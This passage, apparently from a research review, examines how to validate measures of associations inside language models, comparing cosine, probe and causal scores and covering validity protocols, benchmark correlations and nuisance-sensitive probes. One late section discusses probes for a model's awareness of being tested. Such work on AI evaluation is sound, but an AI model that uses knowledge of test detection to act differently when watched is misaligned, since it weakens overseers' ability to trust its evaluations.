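The usual reply to Borsboom is that people have to find out what causes a score, and that they have often done so starting from only rough agreement. Temperature is the favourite example. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes the problem early thermometer makers faced. To read temperature from a column of mercury, they had to know how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but to find that out they already needed a thermometer.

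Instrument makers started from the sense of hot and cold. They noticed that liquids expanded when placed in things that felt hotter, and built devices that showed which of two things was hotter without giving a number. With these they could check that events such as the boiling of water happened at a fairly steady temperature, and they used those events as fixed points for a numerical scale. But thermometers filled with different fluids, all set to agree at the fixed points, disagreed in between. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress on this problem without any theory of heat, by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave noticeably different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. Chang calls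 this process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one and then use the better one to correct the first.

Cronbach and Meehl had used the same example almost fifty years earlier. They wrote that people trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt, because observers could agree on the reading, and because it made other regularities sharper, such as the steady melting points of pure substances. By the time kinetic theory explained why the mercury rose, the sense of touch, which had been the original criterion, counted for very little. They described this as progress "by our bootstraps" and said that intelligence tests had developed the same way. People first trusted Alfred Binet's test because it agreed with teachers' judgments of their pupils. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child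 was stupid, psychologists asked what had misled the teachers.

A researcher could follow Regnault by making parallel versions of each measure, as in a reliability check, and seeing which measure's versions agree most closely. This test needs no reference standard, and a measure that fails it would make a poor standard. But a cosine score that depended entirely on word frequency might pass perfectly, even though it wouldn't measure associations.

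Borsboom's supporters can also accept all of this history. Thermometers worked because temperature caused the mercury to expand, and it did so before anyone could prove it. How people came to know that a measure was valid is a different question from what makes it valid. Freiesleben cites researchers who regard the accounts as complementary for similar reasons, with the net supplying the theory and a causal interpretation added where the evidence allows one. That seems right for associations too. But the thermometer's history is encouraging partly because it ended in a theory that explained the readings, and research on measuring associations is still at an early stage, comparable to judging temperature by touch.

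Judging measures together also takes work that researchers may not do, and without a single standard they can easily end up using measures they haven't validated. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a nomological network, and that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The Construct Validity Protocol

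One remedy is to list the checks in advance. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for measures built from embeddings, the vectors that represent words or texts. They criticize the habit of computing a cosine and calling it "novelty" or "bias".

They give two reasons to distrust such scores. The first is a proof sketch that, under certain assumptions, training on text alone cannot fix the axes of the space, so any single axis may mix the construct with other attributes. This doesn't affect the cosine measure much, since rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged. The second reason is more serious for cosine, which also depends on attributes other than the construct. Suppose each vector has two perpendicular parts, one of length 1 for the construct and one of length 3 for everything else. Two texts that are exact opposites on the construct and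 identical otherwise have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80, so they score as very similar.

Their Construct Validity Protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the construct, list the nuisances that could be mistaken for it, and collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. Then they design a measure that depends less on the nuisances. One option, which Li and colleagues call counterfactual neutralization, is to have a language model rewrite each text without the construct and subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. Finally, they report the results on up to five "validity cards":

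- Stability: whether the scores survive reasonable changes to the procedure, such as a similar encoder or a reworded prompt.
- Convergent validity: whether they agree with an independent measure of the same construct, whose own reliability the researchers also report.
- Discriminant and incremental validity: how well the nuisances alone predict the scores, and whether the scores still help to predict an outside label once the nuisances are in the model.
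- Known groups: whether the scores separate the high examples from the low ones.
- Prediction: whether they predict later outcomes that they should, and fail to predict outcomes that they shouldn't.

Li and colleagues treat stability and the discriminant card as the minimum. Of 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social constructs, they judged that 11 gave rigorous evidence for reliability, one for convergent validity and none for discriminant validity. The labels were coarse, and they recommend that future work have independent raters code the papers twice, so the exact counts matter less than the gap between reliability and the two kinds of validity.

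They tested the two minimum cards on a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the procedure agreed well. Their intraclass correlation, which also penalizes differences in level, was 0.85, and 0.75 is usually considered good. On the discriminant card, a summary of each comment's vocabulary, used as a stand-in for topic, accounted for 78% of the variance in the score. They infer that nuisances largely determine the score. But a summary of vocabulary presumably includes words like "thanks", which are not a nuisance when the construct is gratitude. Adding the score to the nuisances still raised the AUROC for the human labels from 0.966 to 0.983. The result of a discriminant test therefore depends on what the researcher counts as a nuisance, which the protocol cannot determine.

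The protocol was designed for constructs that people can judge by reading a text, so it is harder to apply to associations inside a network. Human raters can say how female the word "nurse" seems, but they cannot rate how strongly a particular network links "nurse" with "female". The convergent card would have to compare one internal measure with another, and the known groups would have to be networks trained to have a strong or weak association. Li and colleagues have not yet carried out the full protocol on a new dataset, even for texts.

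### Agreement across kinds of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, a project that publishes its proposals on a website, deals with the internals of networks. It focuses mainly on circuits, which are sets of components that researchers believe carry out a task together. Its *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires at least two instruments from different families of evidence to identify the same components. For example, one instrument could intervene on the network and the other could analyse its weights. Two kinds of ablation do not meet the requirement, because both provide causal evidence.

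The project measures agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of components that both instruments pick divided by the number that at least one picks. For circuits of up to 20 components, it suggests a threshold of 0.5. Two instruments that each picked ten components would pass if they shared seven (7/13 = 0.54) and fail if they shared six (6/14 = 0.43). Researchers who get a lower figure may not simply keep the instrument they prefer. They have to report the disagreement as a main result, list the components that only one instrument picked, and say which explanation fits best. In the project's own study of subject-verb agreement in a model, a weight analysis and a causal method had a similarity of about zero. The possible explanations it lists are a flaw in one instrument, sensitivity to different real properties, or a circuit that nobody had defined precisely enough.

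Cosine and probe scores would probably belong to the same family, since both read a representation without changing anything. Their correlation of .55 in the invented matrix would then not count as convergent evidence. Only their weaker correlations with the causal measure, .25 and .30, would count. Excluding agreement between similar procedures is sensible, but the families need clearer boundaries. The project classes distributed alignment search as representational although it works by intervening, and its list of instruments allows any two from different rows, so two causal methods would qualify.

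Mechanistic Validity also recommends checking that each instrument is worth comparing. Researchers would recompute a score on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and report what the same procedure gives for random vectors and for an untrained network. In its example, a score of 0.48 is less impressive than it looks, because random vectors score 0.38 and an untrained network scores 0.33. The paper then recommends a multitrait-multimethod matrix with circuits as the traits. Agreement between methods about the same circuit should exceed the similarity of different circuits under one method, as Campbell and Fiske also required. That similarity should exceed the similarity of different circuits under different methods. Applying this last requirement strictly would be a mistake, because the gap between those two similarities is Campbell and Fiske's estimate of the method effect, so an instrument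 with no method effect would fail.

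## Whether measures of the same association agree

The four answers disagree partly about something researchers could check by scoring many words for several associations, each with a cosine, a probe and a causal measure. If scores for the same association agree more closely across methods than scores for different associations agree within a method, the methods are measuring something in common, and it makes sense to ask which should be the standard for it. If they don't, there may be no common construct for a standard to measure, and the view that the measures capture different properties becomes more plausible.

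As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of cosine, probe and causal measures of the same association. Several studies compare some of these measures, or compare them for something other than associations.

### The closest published test

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from the hidden states of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They took 200 candidate concepts from its middle layer, 100 single neurons and 100 features of a sparse autoencoder, and scored each on two traits. Faithfulness is how much altering the concept changes the model's output. Readability is how easily a person could say what the concept is about.

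To measure faithfulness, they either deleted the concept from the hidden state or gave it a very small push, then measured the effect on the output in up to four ways, such as the change in the logit of the correct next word. To measure readability on the input side, they collected the words that activate a concept most strongly and calculated how closely related those words are. A concept activated by "north", "west" and "east" is therefore readable on the input side. For the output side, they did the same with the words that the concept makes the model more likely to write.

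Four of the 14 measures fell short of the required reliability of 0.9. One was a score from GPT-4, which varied from run to run. Two others counted how often the activating words occur in the same text, which works poorly for some concepts. A text that mentions one compass direction often mentions no other, so one of these two measures ranked the compass feature 172nd out of 200, while a measure based on word vectors ranked it first. The fourth combined the small push with the change in the model's training loss.

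The matrix below shows how well the remaining ten measures agree, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of concepts that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ tends to be lower than an ordinary correlation, so the last column gives the equivalent correlation, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Equivalent correlation |
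|---|---|---|
| Two measures of faithfulness | about 0.5 on average | 0.71 |
| Faithfulness and readability | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.45 |
| Input readability and output readability | below 0.15 | below 0.23 |

This passes the easier of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, because measures of the same trait agree better than measures of different traits that use different methods. The harder comparison needs methods that apply to both traits, and ablating a concept can't show how readable it is. There is still a visible method effect, since two measures of faithfulness agreed better when they used the same way of altering the concept or of measuring the output. The average of 0.5 includes those pairs, so it overstates the agreement between measures that share neither.

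The study crosses traits with methods best in one small part, where three people rated the concepts for input and output readability. This gives two traits, each measured by two methods. The cosine-based score for input readability had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings of input readability and 0.24 with their ratings of output readability. The output score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the output ratings and 0.23 with the input ratings. These results are good evidence of convergent and discriminant validity, but only for readability.

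None of this measures an association, because a faithfulness score belongs to a single concept and counts any change in the output. If a researcher deletes the concept of nursing and the model becomes worse at predicting drug names, the faithfulness score goes up, even though the link between nursing and "female" may not have been involved. The scores vary across the 200 concepts according to how well each one explains the model.

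The result is more relevant to the causal standard, which requires different interventions to agree. All the faithfulness measures are causal, and they broadly agreed about which directions matter. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in other layers and in GPT-2, but both models are tiny by current standards.

Later work on larger models also suggests that interpretability and usefulness for steering are separate traits. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Autoencoders with more interpretable features had only a weak tendency to be better for steering (τ = 0.30), and the correlation disappeared when they used only the features with the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions. These correlations are across autoencoders, so the correlation across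 concepts within a single autoencoder could differ.

### Reading and steering the same concepts

Other studies provide the best convergent evidence so far by comparing, across many concepts, how well researchers can read each concept with how well they can steer it.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each set, they computed the mean difference between hidden states for the desired and undesired answers. They measured steerability by how fast the logit difference between the two answers grew as they added more of this vector. They also measured how well the two groups of hidden states separated, for instance by dividing the squared length of the mean difference by the scatter within the groups. Across combinations of question set and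 layer in six models, their two best measures of separation correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82.

Those are high correlations for such different procedures, but there is no discriminant comparison, since each concept has one separation score and one steering score. The two scores also use the same vector, computed from the same examples. In an artificial dataset where Bhattarai and Alhanai knew the true direction of the concept, the separation score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how close the mean difference came to that direction. So the scores may agree because some of the 38 vectors are good estimates and others are poor ones, which could happen even if the associations in the network did not vary in strength.

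*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports even higher agreement between the logit lens and steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts in five models. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and checks whether the right word ranks first. Part of the agreement is a floor effect, because concepts that the lens cannot read at all mostly cannot be steered either. Among the readable concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 or more in larger ones. The logit lens is also partly a causal measure, because it uses the model's own output weights. A trained probe in the same study classified examples with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

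In the same paper, readability scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted steering effects in Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.88, about as well as Llama-8B's own scores did. The agreement between readability and steering therefore mostly reflects differences between concepts. In every model, continents are easy to read and steer, and odd and even numbers are hard. This makes the correlation little help to a company comparing versions of its own network.

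### Benchmarks for the same concept

Researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's logic more fully to the behaviour of AI systems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. It grouped these by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, and correlated the models' rankings on every pair of benchmarks.

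The capability benchmarks lacked discriminant validity, since a ranking for reasoning often agreed as closely with a ranking for knowledge as with another ranking for reasoning. Many safety benchmarks lacked convergent validity. Rankings on two benchmarks for refusal, or two for bias, were often nearly uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

The study also compares the same trait under different methods with different traits under the same method. Among bias benchmarks that score gender and race separately, a benchmark's gender score agreed better with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score. A regression on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal gave a similar result. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. When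 the researchers grouped formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

Individual benchmarks can be mislabelled too. BBQ is a widely reported test of bias, but accuracy on it had a correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was, on average, 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe a situation and then ask for something the passage doesn't say, such as whether the man or the woman is strong. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passed the same check easily.

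It is hard to say how much of this carries over to internal associations. The researchers correlated scores across models without controlling for general ability, a problem that a matrix across words would avoid. The benchmarks are also loosely matched. Two that test for "bias" may define it differently, whereas a researcher can give a probe and a cosine measure the same word lists. The finding about format is the most likely to generalize, because two cosine scores have even more in common than two multiple-choice tests. It is also a problem for the behavioural standard, since the choice of test format can matter more than the choice of concept.

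*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave models two personality questionnaires and counted a trait as distinct if its correlation across the questionnaires exceeded its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. In the invented matrix of 100 occupations, the cosine and probe measures would pass this rule (.55 − .10 = .45) and the cosine and causal measures would fail it (.25 − .10 = .15). But the rule leaves out correlations between different traits on the same questionnaire, so it cannot detect most method effects. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two programs that infer psychological traits from text agreed at only 0.06 on average for the same trait. Correlations between different traits were about as low. The paper takes this as a sign that neither program's scores mix one trait with another, but it is very weak evidence when even scores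 for the same trait hardly correlate.

### Three internal measures and one human pattern

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, chose the methods that come closest to the missing comparison. They started with 272 Taiwanese students who had filled in seven questionnaires. The questionnaires contain 16 scales, including loneliness, life satisfaction and extraversion, which form 120 pairs, each with a correlation among the students. The researchers asked whether language models link the same pairs.

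They looked for the links in three ways:

- For the cosine measure, they told a model that it was a person with the highest or lowest possible answers on one scale, took the mean difference between the two sets of hidden states, and compared the directions for different scales.
- For the probe measure, they put a student's answers to one questionnaire in the prompt, trained linear probes to predict the student's other answers from the hidden state, and correlated the predictions.
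- For the causal measure, they pushed the hidden state along one scale's direction and recorded how the answers on the other scales changed.

They then correlated each set of links between scales with the students' set. This tests Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits show the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses, treating the students as one of the methods. In Llama 8B Instruct, the correlation was 0.37 for cosines, 0.83 for probes and 0.28 for steering. A second steering run, which used mean-difference directions and only the nine scales whose directions were reliable enough, gave a nonsignificant 0.14. The two steering results are compatible, because nine scales make only 36 pairs, and even 0.28 would probably not have been significant with so few.

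The probes appear to perform much better than the other measures, but this is partly because they are trained on the students' own answers, so their predictions tend to reproduce the correlations among those answers. In one version of the analysis, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the students' scores so that the hidden states carried no information about them. The predicted correlations still rose by 0.70 for every 1.00 rise in the human correlations, compared with 1.96 with the real scores. In the main version, they rose by 0.25 after a similar shuffle and by 1.70 with the real scores.

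The methods also disagreed about which models contain the pattern. In Qwen 3B Instruct, the cosines had almost no relation to the human correlations (0.03), but steering gave one of the strongest matches. Noise may explain this, since the directions in small models were unreliable.

The correlations of 0.37, 0.83 and 0.28 don't show that the three methods agree with one another, even partly. Two lists that correlate with a third at 0.37 and 0.28 can correlate with each other at anything from −0.79 to almost 1. Even the cosines and probes could correlate at anything from −0.21 to 0.83. Correlating the three methods directly would need no new human data, because Hsu and colleagues have released their code and the students' answers. The results would be the first convergent evidence from all three kinds of internal measure on the same links, but they would not provide discriminant evidence,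 because each pair of scales has only one kind of link to measure.

### The study that would fill the gap

Cost is no longer a good reason for the lack of a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For about $500, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness. They computed a mean-difference vector for each pair in six models, and tested the vectors by cosine similarity, by classifying unseen stories and by steering. They used these tests to show that the vectors work, but similar scores, arranged by association and method, would form such a matrix.

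A good study could start with one open model and 300 occupation words chosen to vary widely on every association. If the true correlations were .50 for the same association measured by different methods and .30 for different associations measured by the same method, a study with 300 independent words would detect the difference about 84% of the time. Real occupations overlap, so the rate would be somewhat lower.

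The associations could be gender, prestige and danger, plus a meaningless one whose two poles are random lists of words. Agreement between methods on the meaningless association would show how much agreement to expect from the procedures alone.

Each kind of measure should have two versions: cosines with two sets of word lists, probes trained in two ways, and causal scores from ablation and from patching. Steering is a less suitable causal measure because it can give every occupation nearly the same score. Since Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for probing and for changing the output differ, each method should use its own direction, fitted on its own sentences. Causal effects should be measured in logits because changes in probability depend partly on the starting probability. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steering toward "she" raised the word's probability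 by only 0.012, partly because it was already about 0.4.

A direction estimated from few examples can classify well and still be unstable. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors from eight stories for each side of a concept, and these separated unseen stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. But two vectors for the same concept, built from different sets of eight, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, compared with 0.99 for vectors built from two halves of the full collection. A cosine score based on a few dozen examples could therefore disagree with the causal score simply because its direction is noisy. Researchers would need to repeat every measure with fresh examples and report how consistently it ranks the words.

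The second half of the study would compare networks instead of words, using about 100 small networks trained on versions of the same text in which the proportion of female nurses and the prestige of nurses vary independently. This would also help to separate a real relation between associations from overlap between methods, which the trait–method models could not do. Gender and prestige would be nearly unrelated in the text, so a high correlation between their scores would suggest a method effect, unless training itself linked the two.

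With two behavioural tests added for each association, such as pronoun choices and ratings of job applicants, the four views make different predictions.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effect is the standard | Ablation and patching agree closely for each association and follow the changes in the training text | Ablation and patching agree no better with each other than with cosine scores |
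| Behaviour is the standard | The behavioural tests agree, and at least one internal score predicts them | Pronoun choices for gender agree better with pronoun choices for prestige than with ratings for gender |
| Different properties | Two versions of one kind of measure agree closely, but different kinds agree weakly even after correction for noise | Different kinds correlate at close to 1 after correction, in words and in networks |
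| No single standard | All kinds agree moderately for the same association, and no measure does best in every comparison | One measure does best in every comparison |

The partial results suggest that cosine and probe scores would agree moderately and causal scores less well, but the studies' designs differ so much that this is little more than a guess. If all the measures correlated at close to 1, the dispute would matter much less in practice, and researchers could use whichever measure was easiest to compute.

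High agreement across words would not by itself refute the view that the scores measure different properties, since the shared training text could produce that agreement. A sharper test would be to retrain a finished network so that the vector for "nurse" moves away from the female words, then check whether the probe and causal scores change too. If they do not change, the scores that agreed across 300 words were measuring properties that can change independently.

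## Whether a score tracks the association or something correlated with it

Scores can agree across hundreds of words because they all respond to something correlated with the association. For instance, if a gender probe's female training examples mention hospitals too often, the probe can score nurses as female because the network links nurses with hospitals. As long as the hospital link is correlated with the gender association, the score will predict the network's pronouns fairly well. But if retraining removes the network's link between nurses and women, the link between nurses and hospitals will remain, and the score will hardly change.

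People who only want predictions may accept the risk that a score tracks a correlate of the association rather than the association itself. A reference standard must meet a stricter requirement, because researchers use it when two measures disagree, and measures tend to disagree where the association and its correlates diverge. A score that tracks a correlate gets those cases wrong, so it cannot settle the disagreement, however well it predicts on average. No measure is completely free of the influence of correlates, so researchers need to know how large that influence is and whether the usual checks would reveal it.

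### Why accuracy cannot tell two scores apart

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof that accuracy does not reveal the problem. Let T be the target concept, with a value of 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. Let N be a nuisance, an attribute distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data. Now compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + aN, with a between 0 and 1

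Under s₂, every input with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every input with T = 0 scores at most a, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank every input with T = 1 above every input with T = 0, which gives each an AUROC of 1. But only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays fixed.

Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the contaminated score look better than the clean one. Suppose that a is 0.5, that each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that N matches T in 90% of the data. (These numbers are invented.)

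| Examples used to compute the AUROC | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| N matches T 90% of the time | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| N and T are unrelated | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Only examples where N and T differ | 0.92 | 0.76 |

On the correlated data, the contaminated score has the highest AUROC because the nuisance variable helps predict the target. A researcher who chose a probe by AUROC alone would therefore choose the wrong one. The last row shows the problem by including only the examples in which the nuisance variable predicts the wrong label.

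### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured how much real probes depend on a nuisance in four settings, using the language models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. The other two used product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation (words such as "not") in one and first-person words (such as "I") in the other.

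For each setting and model, Klein built 70 ordinary probes from seven layers. The probes included mean differences, logistic regressions, and partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary with the label. Klein resampled the training texts so that the nuisance matched the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

The main test uses edits that change the nuisance attribute but not the target. For the restaurant reviews, people had already written such edits. For the biographies, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. For the product reviews, it replaced phrases, such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then compared each edit with its original, without labels showing which was which, and Klein kept the edit only if both found the target unchanged and nothing else important altered. The share of edits that passed ranged from 41% for restaurants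 to 93% for biographies. Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, to measure how much a score changes when neither attribute does.

Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score after a nuisance edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. For s₂ in the proof, it equals a, because changing N moves the score by a and the gap between the classes is 1 when N and T are unrelated. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target does.

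The table shows the range across probes that were trained on the 90% data and had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
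| Negative sentiment | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

In Qwen, rewriting what a review says about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class, while placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. In the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 probes were equivalent to the best, whose AUROC was 0.998, so accuracy gave almost no basis for choosing among them. Yet the most sensitive of these 65 responded to gender more than four times as strongly as the least sensitive.

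Convergent evidence would not have separated the good probes from the bad ones either, because every near-best service probe responded fully to edits that changed the opinion of the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap. Only the food edits separated them.

A probe's accuracy gives some information about its nuisance sensitivity. Among probes with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between the two ran from −0.61 to +0.38 across the eight combinations of setting and model. It was negative in five, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive. But it was positive for the biographies in both models, and a researcher without nuisance edits would not know whether the correlation was positive or negative in their own case.

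### Dependence that comes from the probe's training data

Most of the probes' sensitivity to the two nuisances in the product reviews came from the correlation in the examples Klein trained them on. In ordinary reviews, negation is about twice as common when the sentiment is negative (64% against 30%), while first-person words are about equally common either way (66% against 68%). If the probes had picked up nuisances because the network itself linked them with the target, they should have been more sensitive to negation. But when Klein trained the probes on data where each nuisance matched the target 90% of the time, typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

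Training on decorrelated data, where the nuisance matches the target only half the time, removed most of the directional effect. Among near-best probes, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in the biographies and both product settings.

In the biography data, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. Suppose someone measured the association between "nurse" and "female" by how much changing a person's gender changes an occupation probe's output. From the same network, they could get 0.42 with a probe trained on data where gender and occupation are correlated, and almost nothing with one trained on balanced data. A gender probe can fail in the same way. If many of the women in its training sentences are nurses, it can learn to treat nursing as a sign of being female, and its output on "The nurse said that" will then indicate a stereotype whether or not the network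 has one. The training sentences should pair each occupation equally often with women and men, or leave occupations out.

After balancing, Qwen's near-best probes still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28 on the restaurant reviews. Individual scores typically shifted by 0.25 of the class gap. The averages understate these shifts because many had opposite signs and cancelled out. Klein attributes part of this to the similarity between the directions for good service and good food in the hidden states, which had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

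The overlap between service and food contaminates a measure of opinions about the service, but it may be what someone wants to measure if they are studying how strongly the network associates good service with good food. Balanced training data help to tell these cases apart, because any dependence that remains after balancing is more likely to come from the network. It could still come from edits that changed more than the food.

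### A better rule for choosing a probe

Klein's alternative to picking the most accurate probe is to pick the one with the highest AUROC on the development examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. The last row of the invented example shows this comparison.

Klein also built probes that erase the nuisance by removing the directions along which it varies within each target class, then run logistic regression on what remains. The table gives the chosen probe's nuisance sensitivity at a training correlation of 90%.

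| Setting | Model | Most accurate ordinary probe | Best ordinary probe where target and nuisance disagree | Same rule, erased probes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
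| Sentiment and first person | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and negation | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The rule lowered AUROC on average by at most 0.012 with ordinary probes and 0.007 with erased probes in any setting. These reductions are small, but a score of 0.34 for the restaurant reviews still shows considerable influence from the nuisance. The rule can also fail in principle, because a score equal to −N ignores the target completely yet is perfect on examples where target and nuisance disagree. Klein therefore treats the AUROC on those examples as a stress test and not as a measure of validity.

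The study tests only the nuisances Klein named. A probe that passes the test for gender could still respond to prestige. The edits are another weak point, because the two judging models agreed poorly to moderately, and two further models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong. The restaurant edits are better supported, since 94% of accepted pairs in a check against human labels were correct, but only 86 of them remained for the main test. All the probes were linear, and both networks had 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of these limits undermines the main result for the biographies, where the edits are simple and 1,451 passed both judges.

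### Other ways to catch a misleading probe

The best-known early check on probe accuracy tests whether a probe has memorized its labels, not whether it tracks something correlated with the association. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can succeed only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

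"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model, and also trained them on a control task that gave each word a random label. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the more complex one could memorize many more of the random labels. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently, with the first layer slightly more accurate than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

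A control task would not detect the score T + aN, because a probe can use gender as a clue to occupation without an unusual ability to memorize. All of Klein's probes were linear, the kind that did well in Hewitt and Liang's test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also criticizes control tasks because giving each word a fixed random label makes them unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task made one probe look the least selective, although the paper's other evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

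In a more direct demonstration, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025, *Probing the Probes*) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the hidden states of ResNet50, an image classifier. For each object, such as a horse, they then trained a second probe to recognize images without horses that the first probe had labelled "horse". Although their positive examples never contained the object, these second probes detected the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two probes for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets.

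Some of what the second probe learned may be legitimate. A horse probe might respond to a cow because it detects four legs, which are a reasonable feature for it to use. The results of a second test are harder to explain this way. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, where chance is 50%. Part of the fall could be due to the composite images looking odd. But the accuracy of probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, which suggests that the ordinary probes had relied heavily on backgrounds such as pastures and roads.

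A score can also track the wording of the researcher's prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it with a direction, the difference between the mean hidden states for prompts that announce a test and those for prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and applied all 36 combinations to the same task texts. Directions computed from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions computed from different wordings.

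The wording also changed the conclusions. In four Qwen2.5 models, the awareness score rose with model size for 21 of the 36 combinations and fell for the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. More test questions would barely have helped, because different wordings ranked the models differently. Noël estimates that a fair comparison would need nine or ten wordings if the models differ as much as published scores imply. If they differ only as much as Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wordings would be enough without more test questions.

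Noël adapted the control task to this kind of direction by randomly swapping the two sides of each contrast, which removes its meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores they were meant to check. One reason is that the test questions were multiple choice and the ordinary requests were not, so a direction that tracked format would also score well. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993.

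The variance figures come from four small models of one family. The exact values were different in two other families, but scores based on a single wording were still unreliable. A company that compares two versions of its network using one set of gender sentences should repeat the comparison with several sets, because another set might reverse the result.

### When the nuisance test itself misleads

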